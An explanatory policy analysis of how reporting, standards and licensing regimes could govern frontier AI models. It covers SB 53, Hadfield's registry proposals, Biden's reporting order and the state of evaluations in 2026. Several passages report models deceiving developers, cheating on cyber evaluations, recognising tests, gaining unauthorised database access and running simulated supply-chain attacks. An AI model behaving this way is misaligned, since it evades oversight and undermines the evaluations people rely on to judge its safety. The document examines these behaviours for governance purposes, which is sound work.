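# Reporting Versus Licensing for Advanced AI Models

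## How do reporting, mandatory standards and licensing differ?

Governments can regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models through reporting, mandatory standards or licensing. A reporting regime requires developers to give information to the government or the public but lets them decide whether to release a model. A mandatory standard sets binding rules for how developers build, test, secure or release a model. A licensing regime forbids an activity, such as training a model or offering it to customers, until a regulator approves it. American states have so far stayed closer to reporting than to licensing. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as John Bailey describes in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

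### Frontier models, thresholds and release

These laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined them as highly capable models that could do severe harm to public safety. Its examples of such harm include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because a new model can have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. Developers look for these abilities with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

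A law has to say which models it covers before anyone has run those tests, so legislators use a stand-in called a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 (2025) applies above 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach that number. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of California's, 10^25 operations, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. Training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2024) points out that better algorithms can give smaller models similar abilities, and that fine-tuning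 or added software tools can make a model more capable after a regulator has classified it.

Release also needs a definition. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets outsiders use, modify, copy or build on it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Internal use, by the developer's own staff and systems, usually starts before deployment. Anderljung and colleagues warn that in-house use and small-scale trials blur the line between developing a model and deploying it, and that a model can have large effects before the public sees it. At the other extreme, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies.

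### Reporting and automatic registration

The regimes differ in what the developer must do, when the regulator acts, what happens if the regulator does not respond, and who must prove what. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. On 10 March, the developer's evaluations show that the model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon and that its safeguards do not reliably prevent this.

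Under a pure reporting regime, the developer must report that finding if the law requires test results, but it has no further duty. Reporting deadlines vary a good deal between laws. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to give notice after its model meets the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. A developer planning a very large training run would know well before 1 March that its model will meet the threshold. But the notice concerns computation and need not include the 10 March test results.

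Under SB 53, developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Californians might therefore first read about the finding on 1 April, with the model already on sale. The statute sets faster deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident": 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a bad evaluation result doesn't qualify as an incident, because the definition requires actual harm or a model deceiving its own developer outside a test.

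In March, the regulator can read any report it has received, ask questions and warn the developer, but it cannot order a delay. The release is lawful on 1 April even if no one in government has read the report. The regulator can penalise the developer for a missing or false report, but it must prove the violation. Neither side has to prove anything about the model's safety. To stop the release, the government would need another legal power, such as the power to issue an emergency order, which temporarily restricts or withdraws a model because of an urgent danger.

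Some reporting regimes require the developer to register before releasing a model. If registration is automatic, submitting a complete form is enough. In the United States, lobbyists and others who act for foreign governments must register with the Department of Justice before they start work, and can go to prison for wilfully failing to, but the department does not assess whether their work is a good idea. Guha and colleagues call this sort of registration a "check-the-box activity". McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed one for AI in *AI Model Registries*, without licences or safety standards. The developer in the example could submit a form with alarming test results on 31 March and release its model the next day, because officials could return the form only if it was incomplete.

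A requirement that applies before release is not necessarily a licence. Guha and colleagues class both registration and licensing as premarket requirements and distinguish them by the amount of government review, which is small for registration and large for licensing. A statute can also call a licence a registration. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, so the registration is a discretionary licence, meaning that it depends on an official's judgement.

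### Notification with a waiting period

A notice followed by a compulsory wait falls between automatic registration and a discretionary licence. Large mergers in the United States work this way under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The companies notify the competition authorities and wait, usually 30 days, while the authorities review the deal. They may then complete it unless the authorities have asked for more information or gone to court.

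Suppose the AI developer must wait 30 days after filing a notice before it can release the model. If it can file on 1 March, the wait ends on 31 March and the release goes ahead on schedule. The regulator spends that time reviewing a description of the model, and will learn of the dangerous capability only if the law also requires updates to the notice. If the notice must include the evaluation results, the developer cannot file before 10 March and the wait runs to 9 April, but the regulator has evidence about the model to review during the wait.

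During the waiting period, the regulator can object on grounds listed in the statute, and it normally has to make the case for stopping the release. An understaffed agency may not do this in time, in which case the model is released with the problem unfixed. Drafters can bring waiting periods and licensing much closer together. If the regulator can restart the clock as often as it likes by asking another question, it has something close to the power to license. Similarly, a licence that the law treats as granted after 30 days without an answer works much like a waiting period.

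### Mandatory standards

A mandatory standard regulates how a developer acts, while a reporting duty only requires it to disclose information. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes standards that state a broad principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they also go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

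Suppose the law forbids releasing any model that can help a non-expert build a biological weapon unless its safeguards pass a specified test. From 10 March the developer knows it may not release the model on 1 April without a fix, and no official has to tell it so. But the developer also decides for itself whether the fix is good enough. American carmakers are in the same position. They certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a car before it goes on sale, but the regulator can test cars afterwards and order recalls.

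If the developer concludes on 30 March that its safeguards now meet the standard, it can release on 1 April without waiting for anyone's approval. The regulator steps in when it finds a breach, which it must prove. Proving it could take a while if the legal standard is only "safe and secure". Anderljung and colleagues list penalties ranging from public naming and fines to exclusion from the market.

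Most enforcement of mandatory standards happens after release, but a standard can also apply earlier, for example by requiring protection against theft from the day training ends. The regulator can then act on a breach before release if it knows of one. Some statutes also let a regulator ask a court to prevent a breach that it can see coming. After release, an order to withdraw a model works if the developer runs it on its own computers and can switch off access. The same order achieves very little for an open-weight model, which leaves the regulator with a fine.

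### Licensing

Under a discretionary licence, the developer has to persuade the regulator first. Anderljung and colleagues describe a deployment licence that the regulator would grant and keep in force if the developer showed that it complied with safety standards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of an aircraft and its parts with a type certificate, and a manufacturer needs a separate certificate to produce copies.

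Under licensing, our developer would apply in March with its evaluation results attached, and would bear the burden of showing that its safeguards contain the weapons capability. Release on 1 April would be illegal unless the regulator had granted the licence by then, whether it had refused, asked for further tests or not finished its review. Under a waiting period, the developer could eventually release the model if the regulator did not respond. US chemicals law moved from a waiting period to required approval in 2016. A regulator can also attach conditions to a licence, and revoke it later if the developer stops meeting the terms.

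A deployment licence does not cover internal use, so the developer could use the model for its own research from 2 March. Anderljung and colleagues therefore also discuss licences for development, and cite as a precedent the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights. Under a development licence, the regulator would have made its first decision before training began, when there was no finished model to evaluate. It would have had to judge the developer's security, risk assessment and general practices instead.

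The table compares the four arrangements, and assumes that the regulator has received the finding of 10 March.

| | Reporting, including automatic registration | Notification with a waiting period | Mandatory standard | Discretionary licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer must** | File a true and complete report | File, then wait | Comply with the rule | Obtain approval |
| **Regulator acts** | When a report is missing or false | During the wait | Mostly after a breach | Before release |
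| **If the regulator stays silent** | Release is lawful | Release is lawful once the wait ends | Release is lawful if the model complies | Release is unlawful |
| **Who must prove what** | Regulator: that the report is missing or false | Regulator: that there are grounds to object | Regulator: that the developer broke the rule | Developer: that the model meets the conditions |
| **Regulator's options, 10 to 31 March** | Read, ask, warn | Object or ask for more | Enforce rules on testing and security; under some laws, seek a court order | Approve, refuse, set conditions, ask for more |
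| **Regulator's options from 1 April** | Penalise bad reporting | Object until 9 April, if the developer filed on 10 March | Fine, or order changes or withdrawal | Keep withholding approval, or revoke it once granted |

### Combining them

Existing laws combine these approaches. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires companies to register every substance they produce or import above one tonne a year, but to get authorisation only for substances of high concern, as McKernon and colleagues describe. All American makers of medical devices must register, but the lowest-risk devices face only controls that apply after sale, while some higher-risk devices need approval before sale.

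The AI laws are also mixtures. A staff analysis for the California State Assembly said that SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach", and the statute doesn't require developers to get official approval before a release. But it does require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which describes the severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. The framework is a mandatory standard, although the developer chooses its content. If the developer in the example had promised in its framework never to release a model with this capability behind weak safeguards, the release on 1 April would break the law.

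The EU goes further by requiring developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for the risks that the most capable models pose. Under Article 52, a company that considers its model harmless despite crossing the threshold must demonstrate this, or the extra duties apply. This places the burden of proof on the developer but does not create a licence, because the release does not depend on the outcome.

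*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that pairs a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. If a release is lawful until the government intervenes, this power is not licensing, however strong it is, because the developer does not need permission. This distinction can be lost in comparisons between countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which scores national regimes, counts approval, licensing and filing requirements under a single indicator, so a country where developers only file a form can satisfy it as well as one where they need a regulator's consent.

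Legislators can also introduce requirements in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually might need approval for particular runs. Anderljung and colleagues also want regulators to receive reports, and would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. McKernon and colleagues want reports too, but would keep licences and standards out of the registry. Under all three proposals, the government would be told about the model in the example. They differ on what else the law should require by the time the test results arrive on 10 March, and on how much evidence of danger legislators should wait for before adding those requirements.

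## What would a registry that only collects reports require?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has co-written the main proposals for an AI registry without standards or licences. The first, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023), appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It argued that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose. It proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 give a government office a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not the model itself or the data files. Nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and a developer that filed a deceptive description would at minimum lose its registration.

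The proposal, a short commentary, left most of the details open. McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues worked them out in September 2024. They excluded standards and licences mainly because they thought AI safety testing was too immature to support either.

### Which models qualify, and when

Under the 2024 design, a model qualifies for registration if it crosses any one of four thresholds. The first three are 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one), and 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses at any one time. The fourth is a lower compute threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data about nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, hacking or self-replication, and for models that have demonstrably made such things easier.

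McKernon and colleagues offered these numbers as an example that would exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and cover the next generation. The largest known training set at the time, for Meta's Llama 3.1, was about a sixth of the data threshold. Fixed thresholds go out of date, however, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months, according to estimates they cite. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with between a sixth and an eighth of the computation, and might not have to register. They therefore expect regulators to keep revising the thresholds.

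Developers would have to register before giving the public access to a model, whether through an online service or by publishing its parameters. American drug companies file earlier, before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers file before they start manufacturing. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline for AI but rejected it for now, because a developer can't report the abilities of a model it hasn't finished and many experimental models never reach the public. They concede that a model can do harm before deployment, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing. Under their deadline, a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff would never have to register it. The design also sets no minimum gap between filing and release, so officials might have no time to read a filing before the model is released.

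Developers release new versions often, and a full filing for each would be too much work for everyone involved. The design lets a developer group similar versions into a "family" and describe only the most capable ones. A new version needs a full filing if it exceeds the family's previous best by, for example, 20% in size, compute or training data, or if it does much better on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer reports only its name. A developer could game this by putting every model in one family, so each member would have to meet the family's strictest requirements.

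Developers would also have to review their entries twice a year and confirm or correct them. This would catch changes that don't involve a new model, such as weaker security around an old one. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly updates would burden developers without revealing much more, and that annual ones would leave officials with stale information.

### What developers would file

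A developer already knows most of the information in the filing. The table lists the categories in the 2024 design and what a government could do with each.

| Information | What the developer files | What it lets a government do |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer and model** | Legal name, address, emergency contact, deployment date, whether the model is still on the market | Find the responsible company, serve legal papers on it, reach it in an emergency |
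| **Openness** | Licence terms; whether outsiders can obtain the parameters, training data or code | Identify models that nobody can recall |
| **Size and compute** | Total and active parameters; all training computation, including fine-tuning | Compare models, forecast progress, decide which models a later rule should cover |
| **Training data** | Amount, and types chosen from a list (genetic data, for example) | Notice models trained for hazardous fields |
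| **Architecture** | A general description, too vague to copy | Interpret the figures for size and compute |
| **Hardware** | Total computing capacity; any cloud provider used | Estimate what the developer could train or run |
| **Security** | Measures protecting the parameters, data and code | See which models would be easy to steal |
| **Evaluations** | Methods and results of tests already run, including successful attempts to defeat safeguards | Learn of dangerous abilities, compare how developers test |
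| **Uses** | A few plain sentences on the model's purpose and its main alternative uses | Aim later rules at risky uses |
| **Monitoring** | What the developer tracks after release, and what makes it respond or alert officials | Judge whether the developer would notice misuse |

The evaluation results are probably the most useful part of the filing for safety, but developers have a lot of control over them. Developers must report any tests they run but don't have to run any, so one that never looked for weapons capabilities has no results to report on them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A registry partly remedies this, because officials with filings from every leading developer can see who skipped a test that the others ran. They can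 ask that developer why, but they can't order it to run the test.

Some omissions are concessions to developers. The summary of the 2024 design lists the provenance of training data, but its detailed recommendations would not initially require developers to disclose sources or copyright status, since companies guard these closely and fear lawsuits. The design also omits the location of data centres, because a leaked list would help saboteurs and spies. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records, as an example of a government leak.

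### Confidentiality, fines and buyers' checks

Only approved officials would see the filings. The public could use an online portal only to check whether a developer had registered a particular model. These limits would protect trade secrets and keep test results from people who might use them to find out what a model can be made to do. But outside researchers couldn't spot errors in the filings, so the agency would need staff who could. Under the proposal, the government would run the registry itself, with little outsourcing, partly to build this expertise.

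A developer that fails to register, or files false information, would pay a fine. The authors prefer a percentage of annual turnover, because a fixed sum large enough to worry a big AI company could bankrupt a small research team. They don't propose a figure but cite the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of global turnover for the worst violations.

The 2024 design relies mainly on making buyers check for registration. A business that uses a model above the thresholds would have to verify that the developer had registered it, and could be fined for failing to. Similarly, American employers must check that new staff may legally work in the country, and pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. A phone maker that wanted to build a chatbot into its handsets would demand proof of registration before signing a contract, so a developer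 that hadn't registered its model would lose sales long before an inspector arrived. The design also allows fines for individual users, though it describes prosecuting the public as a doubtful use of resources.

Buyers would struggle to tell whether a model must be registered, because the duty applies only to models above the thresholds and a customer can't see how much computation went into a model. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to solve this by guaranteeing in contracts with large clients that a model either is on the registry or doesn't need to be. That should work for a phone maker with a legal department, but a small firm that downloads an open-weight model may have nobody to ask for a guarantee.

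### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Hadfield returned to the idea in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, which also covers AI agents and private regulators. Hadfield still wants disclosure only, with no required standards or tests. The proposed filing is much the same as before but now includes the sources of the training data.

She gives a clearer reason for where the threshold should be. She places it where the government's knowledge runs out, a problem she calls "legibility", rather than where models become dangerous. The 2024 design mixed these two purposes, which can require moving the threshold in opposite directions. If the registry exists to show officials what is new, the threshold can rise as today's largest models become familiar, but if it exists to catch dangerous models, the threshold has to fall as better algorithms let smaller models do the same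 things. A legislature would need to choose between these purposes before it could update the number sensibly.

The bigger change is that Hadfield now describes registration as an "off-switch". Since buyers must check a model's status, the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Her example is a developer that discloses a dangerous ability other developers have not yet tested for. That report could lead officials to suspend another company's model. For a suspension to take effect quickly, buyers would need to check continually, and she suggests that their software might do so each time it sends a request to a model. She leaves open whether the duty to check should extend to a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it only internally. Suspension would be hard to enforce in that case, because the business already has its copy and could run it without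 checking the registry.

Hadfield also wants to register AI agents, which carry out general instructions by taking actions such as signing contracts or buying goods. Registration would let people find out whom to sue if something went wrong, and the government could revoke an agent's registration if it broke the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a related scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, in which basic registration gives an agent an identifier and a fuller version records its function, its responsible deployer and its access to data. Deployers that choose the fuller version would gain legal protections, so the scheme rewards them for registering instead of shutting them out of the market if they don't.

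### Does the design contain pre-approval?

Like a licence, the 2024 registry applies before release and shuts unregistered models out of much of the market. The law doesn't call it a licence, but that may make little difference to a developer that can't sell its model without registering it.

But registration depends only on filing, so the developer in the earlier example could register despite its alarming test results of 10 March. The design as written therefore does not include pre-approval.

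However, very little would need to change to add a licensing requirement. The buyers' checks would work just as well for a licence, because buyers only see whether a model is on the list, not how it got there. Hadfield's comparisons show this, since they include company and car registration but also the registration of doctors and pesticides, which a government or professional body must first approve. Five details of the statute would decide which kind of registration AI developers faced.

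A law creating a registry that only collects reports must first settle when registration takes effect. The 2024 design has officials give each model a unique identifier and a digital certificate that developers can show to customers. If these are issued automatically when the developer submits the form, filing is enough. If an official has to issue them and the law sets no deadline, an understaffed office can keep a model off the market by not responding, and the developer in effect needs permission to release it.

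Drafters must also define a complete form. Hadfield wants disclosure to be "reasonably comprehensive", and the 2024 design would require a description of the architecture detailed enough for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones. These aims are sensible but leave room for judgement, and an official who can keep returning a form as inadequate can delay a release indefinitely. A statute could prevent this by listing the required fields, allowing officials to reject a form only if a field is blank, and using later penalties to deal with poor answers.

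The paper recommends that, once better evaluations exist, developers should have to include them in order to register. This may eventually move its proposal away from pure reporting. A rule that a developer must run a particular test and report the score would be a mandatory standard, though registration could still be automatic. If the developer also needed a score that officials considered good enough, registration would become a licence.

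Under the 2024 design, a developer that misses a twice-yearly update would presumably pay a fine and keep selling. If registration instead lapsed until an official accepted the update, the developer would need the government's consent every six months to keep selling.

Suspension is the hardest case. In the 2023 proposal, a developer could lose its registration for filing deceptively, which is a penalty for bad reporting. Hadfield's off-switch would let officials act on danger even when the developer had reported honestly, which makes it both useful and risky. If officials use it after release and the government has to show the danger, it is an emergency power. But suppose our developer registers on 31 March, and an official reads the test results and suspends the registration the next morning until the company proves that its safeguards work. The developer now has to persuade the government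 that its model is safe before it can release it. Hadfield doesn't say what grounds would justify a suspension, how long it could last or who would have to prove what. A legislature that wanted an off-switch without a licence would have to specify all of these, and probably give developers a quick appeal to a court.

### Who should receive the reports?

The registry sends everything to the government. Kolt, Hadfield and colleagues would send some of the information to other AI developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society. They divide it into three categories.

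| Category | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| **Development and deployment** | Current and upcoming training runs, compute, data, training techniques, usage statistics | Government only |
| **Risks and harms** | Evaluation results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| **Mitigations** | Safeguards, security standards, customer screening | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

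In biosecurity, for instance, only the government would learn which biological data a developer had used in training, but rival developers and outside experts would also learn whether the resulting model could explain how to obtain a pandemic pathogen. Competitors would see our developer's finding of 10 March and could test their own models for the same problem, without waiting for an official to realize that those models might have it too. In a confidential registry, they would hear about the finding only if the government chose to warn them.

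Developers have reasons not to tell competitors about their failures. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive any. They would also let developers report anonymously to competitors, though they admit that competitors might guess the source from the type of test. Under a voluntary scheme, companies could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. A compulsory scheme could protect companies from legal liability for what they disclose, and penalise false reports. None of these measures requires barring anyone from the market, so the scheme is less like a licence than the registry is.

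The categories are not always easy to separate. A new method for making a model follow instructions can reduce risk, but it can also make the model a better product, and a company might reasonably want only the government to see it. Kolt and colleagues also ask whether developers should report a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain level of capability, but they don't choose between the two. That choice would determine whether anyone heard about a finding like the one on 10 March before the model went on sale.

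### The American reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a compulsory reporting regime. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the Carnegie proposal. It required the Department of Commerce to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. The reporting requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's parameters, what they did to protect those parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

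The order reached developers earlier than the registry would, because it applied to companies that were developing such a model or had shown an intention to. The government could therefore learn of a training run before it finished. In September 2024, a year into the order, McKernon and colleagues knew of no existing model above 10^26 operations, so companies mainly had plans to report. But the order gave customers nothing to check, and a developer's failure to file did not make its model illegal to sell.

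Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information for national defence. Commerce had started requiring reports by 29 January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Republican politicians and some industry groups questioned whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement. The institute found their arguments weak, but noted that an indefinite duty to report was unusual because the government had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of defence-related industries.

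Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a regular reporting duty in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposed rule called for quarterly reports on large models and computing clusters, including plans for the next six months, and that officials would follow up each report with questions. Another law firm, Winston & Strawn, pointed out in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to restrict through export controls. The reporting rule would not itself have stopped anything, but the same bureau also runs the export licensing system.

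The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Hadfield and her co-authors had suggested in 2023 that a registry might be started under existing laws. Biden's order showed that this could be done within months, but also that the next president could undo it on his first day in office. Trump's own 2026 order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary oversight rather than licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

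## Why leave standards and licences out of a reporting law?

The Biden order's reporting duty set no safety standard that a model had to meet, and Hadfield's registry wouldn't either. McKernon and colleagues give the fullest defence of this choice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mandatory standards and licences work well in mature industries, where people understand the risks and the remedies and officials can enforce the rules with confidence.
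2. AI is not yet such an industry. Safety evaluations, security at AI laboratories, incident reporting and general safety standards are all immature.
3. Rules written now would enforce behaviour whose effects nobody understands well. They would also slow releases and cost everyone more than a registry.
4. A registry gives officials the information and the practice they need to write better rules later.
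5. Governments should therefore start with a registry, and add rules only if the evidence shows a clear need.

McKernon and colleagues don't oppose later rules. They expect a registry could help a government enforce licences, limit access to the most powerful models or even pause development, but they deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation.

The argument conflates the claim that a registry should be separate from any safety rules with the claim that there should be no safety rules for now. Immaturity supports only the second claim. A legislature could satisfy the first by passing a registry law and a separate standards law on the same day.

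Immaturity is also a stronger objection to some rules than to others. Schuett and colleagues agree that regulators understand the risks poorly and that many safety practices are new, but they conclude that governments should impose standards now, mostly as broad principles. Developers would work out how to comply under close oversight from regulators and outside experts, and the rules would become more specific as knowledge improved. If Schuett and colleagues are right, the second premise rules out a law that prescribes a particular test, but not one that requires developers to keep their systems safe and secure.

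### The evidence dilemma and feasibility

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because government bodies can check what companies disclose and later laws can draw on the results.

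This argument depends on bad rules being hard to remove. That is a reasonable fear about statutes, although a legislature can write in an expiry date. Executive orders are easier to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's within a day of taking office. Singer and colleagues also think the other side of the dilemma has become more pressing. They note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

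*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* examines whether the main proposals for regulating AI are feasible. Guha and colleagues call a proposal technically feasible if experts agree on engineering methods that would implement it. Institutional feasibility depends on who in government would enforce the proposal and whether they would have the staff and skills to do so. A proposal can pass both tests and still fail to reduce the harm it was meant to address, a problem they call regulatory mismatch.

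Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to obtain them. The result helped prompt calls for licensing. Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If the information is already public, a licence for language models may do little, and controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more. Their comparison used 2023 models, so it is weak evidence of what models can add now, but a regulator would still need to ask what a model adds to what people can already find.

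A policy brief about the article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release. Setting these up would take "months, if not years". The brief adds that many of its concerns also apply to registration and disclosure. A disclosure law may demand information that nobody can collect, and the agency needs experts to check what it receives. A registry's thresholds may not reflect actual risk. Anyone who cites this analysis against licensing therefore has to explain how a registry would handle many of the same problems.

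These works also have overlapping authors, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, the feasibility article and the Carnegie report, and collaborated on the 2024 registry design. He has since moved to Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

### What evaluators can measure in late 2026

McKernon and colleagues described AI safety testing as it stood in September 2024. The strongest evidence that it has since matured comes from computer security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes AISI's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into.

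The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 of its attempts that finished. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

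Regulators had no test result like this in 2024. It is clear and repeatable, and a government body got it from four days of testing before OpenAI released the model. A legislature could base a rule on it, such as one forbidding the release of any model that can break into such a network unless the developer restricts its use for hacking.

Evaluators can also measure some kinds of misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Governments can compare models too. AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

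These results also bear on the fourth premise, that a registry builds expertise. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Its staff learned by testing models with the voluntary cooperation of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and they didn't need a compulsory registry. A registry would still help a government whose evaluators lost that cooperation, but reading filings is probably a slower way to learn than testing models.

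### Where measurement is failing

The Zero Energy test measured what the models could do under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. So the test doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

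The range also stopped being useful for comparing the strongest models the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." When two models succeed on every attempt, their success rates can't show which is more capable.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has had the same trouble with its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) discusses the organization's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because the model had solved nearly everything in the test. Another problem was that METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks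 and had estimated the times for the rest.

METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

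Outside analysts trust METR's time horizon trend more than the scores of individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model scored at 27 hours could have a horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This is a problem for regulators because a rule has to classify individual models and can't rely on the trend as a forecast can.

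The difficulty labels in a test can mislead as well. The security firm Irregular sorts its hacking challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with each level, from 14% on Easy to 17% on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. A law that set its threshold at "Hard" would be relying on a label that doesn't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

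Results also depend on how the evaluator runs the test. AISI found that letting models use more computation changes their measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

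It is also unclear how far test scores apply to ordinary work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the two sets measure different kinds of work, but a gap that large would matter to anyone setting a legal threshold.

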